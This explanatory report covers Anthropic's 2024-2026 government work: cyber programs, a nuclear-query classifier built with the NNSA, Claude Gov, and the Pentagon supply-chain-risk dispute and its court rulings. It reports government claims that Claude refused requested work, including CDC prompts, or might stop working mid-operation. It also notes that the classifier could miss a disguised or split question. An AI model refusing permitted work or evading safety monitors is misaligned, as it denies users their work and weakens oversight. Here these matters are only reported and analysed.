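Criminals know that smaller governments often can't afford good security staff. In June 2026 Anthropic set aside up to $15 million in Claude credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller ones could apply for up to $100,000 each, StateScoop reported. More than half of the states have since received models and technical support. The help included scanning and patching code, responding to incidents, and staging mock attacks, according to *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026).

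The Cyber Mission followed on October 8. Anthropic (2026) named the protection of government systems as one of its aims, but the two new programs launched with it serve other groups. One offers free scans to open-source software projects. The other provides models, engineers and threat research to eleven companies, including CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hitachi, that secure power grids, water systems and transport networks. For governments, the Cyber Mission mostly continues what began in June, although a town's government also has an interest in the security of a water supply it doesn't run.

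Finding flaws is easier than fixing them. Constantin (2026) explained in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that utilities often can't shut down industrial equipment to install a fix, so known flaws may remain unfixed for years. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, found it unclear how the partners would test fixes without disrupting service, or who would pay for the computing. Anthropic conceded that AI cannot solve many of the problems of defending infrastructure.

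### The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons design. One of the weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore in California, made Claude available to about 10,000 staff in July 2025. That December, Anthropic joined the department's Genesis Mission, an initiative to speed up science with AI.

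Anthropic proposed to give the laboratories' researchers access to Claude and a team of engineers, who would build AI agents for the department's priorities and connect Claude to scientific instruments. It suggested uses such as faster energy permits, early warning of pandemics, and searches through fifty years of the department's research. The company described these plans as things it "seeks to" do. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic alongside OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

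The companies later put resources into the plans. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) named Anthropic among the contributors in October, and the company has committed $150 million over three years.

### A classifier for nuclear questions

Anthropic's most fully documented project with the government is a filter for dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. It began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the American nuclear stockpile, started testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal anything useful to a bomb maker. Hruby, who later joined the council, was running the agency then. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the testing took place in a top secret environment with Amazon's help, and Anthropic believed no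 frontier model had been used in such an environment before.

A company can't easily do this work alone, because much of what makes an answer dangerous is classified. Anthropic's staff might not recognize a dangerous answer. The NNSA's experts would, but they can't share the classified information that explains why it's dangerous. Anthropic also didn't want to give a weapons agency its users' conversations.

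Anthropic described how the two sides got around this. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level it could share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic then generated artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, based on NNSA examples. The classifier labeled them, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

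In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and never flagged a harmless one. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier got 3.8 percent of all prompts wrong, and every error was a missed harmful prompt. Since it missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, they must have made up about 73 percent of the total (3.8/5.2). The 300-prompt test therefore had around 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

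Zero false positives in 80 harmless test conversations doesn't rule out a significant error rate. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 percent of harmless nuclear conversations would still get that result about one time in twenty. Real use is also very different from the test set. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were dangerous, a false positive rate of 1 percent would produce about ten false positives for every real threat.

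The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately dangerous prompts and didn't know it was running. This was a better test than the artificial prompts, but Anthropic did not say how many the classifier caught or missed.

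The classifier's misses are harder to study. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, so the score may be a poor measure of how well it catches an expert who disguises a question or splits it into innocent parts. Outsiders also can't check the list of warning signs. Still, Anthropic probably couldn't have built the classifier without the NNSA, and it planned to share the method with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

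### Claude Gov and classified networks

Claude Gov is a different product from Claude for Government. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced it that June as a set of models for agencies that work with classified information, and only people in classified environments can use it. The models refuse less often when given classified material. They are also better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, interpreting cybersecurity data, and working in languages and dialects that matter to the agencies.

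The change in refusals makes sense for these customers because intelligence analysts routinely read classified documents. On the public internet, a document marked "secret" is probably a leak, and a cautious model may decline to process it. Anthropic said Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement included no results, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences are.

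Agencies do classified work on networks cut off from the public internet, so their analysts can't reach Claude through Anthropic's ordinary servers. In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir announced a way to give them access. Amazon's cloud hosts Claude in a protected environment approved for data up to the secret level. Palantir makes Claude available inside its data analysis software, which many military and intelligence agencies already use. Staff can ask Claude to search and summarize large collections of documents, look for patterns and help draft assessments.

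The arrangement saved Anthropic years of work, because its partners already had the security approvals and the customers. But it put two companies between Anthropic and the people using its model. On a closed network, Anthropic can't watch for misuse as it does on its public service, so it has to rely much more on the model's training and the terms of its contracts.

In April 2026, the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's blacklist. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that about 40 organizations had access, and Anthropic had named only 12 of them. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, but most of the others were searching their own systems for flaws.

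Anthropic's usage policy would have ruled out some of this work, so the company wrote exceptions into government contracts. It decides case by case, based on an agency's mission and legal powers and whether the safeguards are good enough. The exceptions it described in June 2024 let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering human trafficking or covert influence campaigns, or warning of military action. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking, and designing or using weapons.

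Less than two years later, Anthropic's position was much more permissive. In its February 2026 *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company supported every lawful national security use of Claude except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

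## The dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring its AI into the department's work. Military users already had Claude Gov, whose usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations. But the policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

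These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had not been very concerned about the limits before. While they were in force, its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret facility clearance.

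### The argument over who decides

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

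The Pentagon objected that a vendor should not decide which lawful missions its product serves. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and voters can remove the president who commands it but not Anthropic's executives. The Pentagon also worried that officers might have to decide what counts as "autonomous" in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael later described the offer as a demand for an "approval role" in operations.

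Amodei replied that Anthropic knew where its product was likely to fail. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that existing surveillance law was written before AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Anthropic offered to allow Claude's use in missile defense, where the target is a weapon and a system may have seconds to react. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

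The Pentagon has the stronger argument about democratic control. But suppliers often say what their products are unfit for, and a customer who disagrees can buy from someone else. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could do that, and the lawsuits are about the much harsher measures it took.

### From the Maduro raid to the ban

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor, identified in press reports as Palantir, about its use of Claude in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeals court opinion at length. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic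 had no objection to the use. The Pentagon's file on the case does not make clear whether the executive was asking about Claude's reliability, the legality of the raid or something else.

On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. The dispute also became public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

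Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential to it.

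Amodei refused on February 26, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

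Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defense contractors.

The two sides were still negotiating. In a memo to staff on February 27, which The Information published the following week, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analyzing "bulk acquired data." That phrase covered the commercial records that worried the company most. On March 2, Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

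The email is consistent with the memo if the danger came from Anthropic's contract terms, because better terms might have removed it. But in that case the Pentagon was worried about the terms, not about Anthropic secretly sabotaging its software.

### Two laws and two courts

The government usually applies the supply-chain risk label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, as Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Hegseth relied on two laws that define the risk differently. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the newer law, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on March 9.

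| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
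| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

Under the 2018 law, the manipulation must also be done "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how a product works or how people use it. Sabotage and malice suggest secrecy, but Anthropic had written its limits into a contract. The D.C. Circuit therefore had to decide whether a supplier can "manipulate" a product by openly restricting it.

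Two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel decided that it can. Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once blocked work that government users requested. He also cited the Maduro episode, which he said had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

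Anthropic argued that it had no back door or kill switch and could not alter a model once the military had installed it. The majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. This is the strongest part of the opinion because the military and its contractors, who test every version before using it, could easily miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

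The examples are weaker. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its prompts, but the agency was using the commercial model and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. The majority's reasoning could also apply to Anthropic's competitors, because they train their models to refuse some requests. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

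The law also requires the Pentagon to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over examining every contractor's use of Claude. Yet in June a presidential memo required vendors to get government approval before disabling or modifying models that troops depend on, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. That rule addresses much the same danger without excluding any vendor. But it relies on vendors to obey it, and the Pentagon said it could not trust Anthropic.

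### Notice and free speech

The 2018 law normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the government excludes it. An agency may delay both for urgent national security reasons, which the Pentagon claimed to have. The majority found that any mistake on this point was harmless because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority also held that the Pentagon could hear from Anthropic afterward without violating the company's constitutional right to due process, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly.

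Anthropic claimed that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects those views but found that they had not caused the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, thought "manipulate" should mean something subversive and deceptive, like the sabotage and malicious tampering that precede it in the list. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labeled a national security threat.

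Her reading fits the list better. The majority can point out that in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary," but a change in who can pose the risk doesn't establish what they have to do to pose it. If openly setting terms is enough to pose that risk, the secretary can threaten almost any software supplier during a contract negotiation.

### The ruling in California

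A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, had ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She struck down the designation under the older law because that law covers covert acts, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would commit one. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorized it.

Lin also found serious faults in the process. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with the company. Nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered less intrusive measures. The government's reasons shifted. On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic presented evidence that it couldn't, he wrote only about the risk from new versions.

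The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, so both courts could be right about the definitions. Their rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and should have let the company respond first.

Lin has the better evidence on free speech. Michael's own memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. In the Pentagon's favor, Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract term and carried it out when Anthropic refused. But by then Amodei had been arguing his case in public for weeks, and the government announced its punishment the day after his statement. The contract dispute and the criticism probably both contributed to the punishment.

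### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

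The full court had not announced a decision by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split between the two courts is another reason for the full court to step in. If the full court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

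### What Anthropic lost

Civilian agencies reacted to Trump's order within days. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury ended its use. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for nuclear questions, sent the company stop-work orders.

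Most of this damage was temporary. On March 26, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law, and in August she made her decision permanent. Civilian agencies can now buy Claude, and in October GSA agreed to a discount for public bodies.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to the Mythos 5 model, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*.

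In September, Michael, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said about 90 percent of its classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The original 180-day period would have ended on September 1, so the Pentagon was slightly behind schedule, perhaps because Claude was hard to replace.

The effects reach beyond the Pentagon's own systems. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic made that forecast while seeking an injunction, and Lin's ruling has since removed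 the broadest measures.

Even if Anthropic wins before the full court, it might not regain much of its military work. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and it has already done the work of switching. A win would mainly let Anthropic compete again and sell through defense contractors.

### The part played by Chhabra and the council

There is no public evidence that Chhabra took part in the negotiations. Lin's account of the dispute names three people on Anthropic's side: Amodei, who negotiated; Heck, who joined him at the meeting with Hegseth; and Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector, who explained in a court declaration how the military runs Claude. Michael did not name the executive who asked about the Maduro operation. On February 17, a week before the meeting with Hegseth, Chhabra testified to Congress's China commission about India.

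Chhabra may well have advised Amodei in private, since the subject is part of his job. But the company sent Amodei and its head of policy to meet Hegseth, and Chhabra would have been an awkward choice as a former Biden official.

Public accounts of the dispute also don't show any member of the advisory council negotiating or speaking for Anthropic, not even Patrick Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon.

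If any council member contributed to the dispute, the court briefs are the most likely place to find it. Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one brief supported the government. Former senior national security officials filed one of the fifteen, and former service secretaries and retired officers filed another. The court listed those signers only as groups, so its list does not show whether any council member was among them. ChinaTalk, the podcast that interviewed Chhabra in 2025, also joined a brief for Anthropic, but that is not evidence that he was involved.
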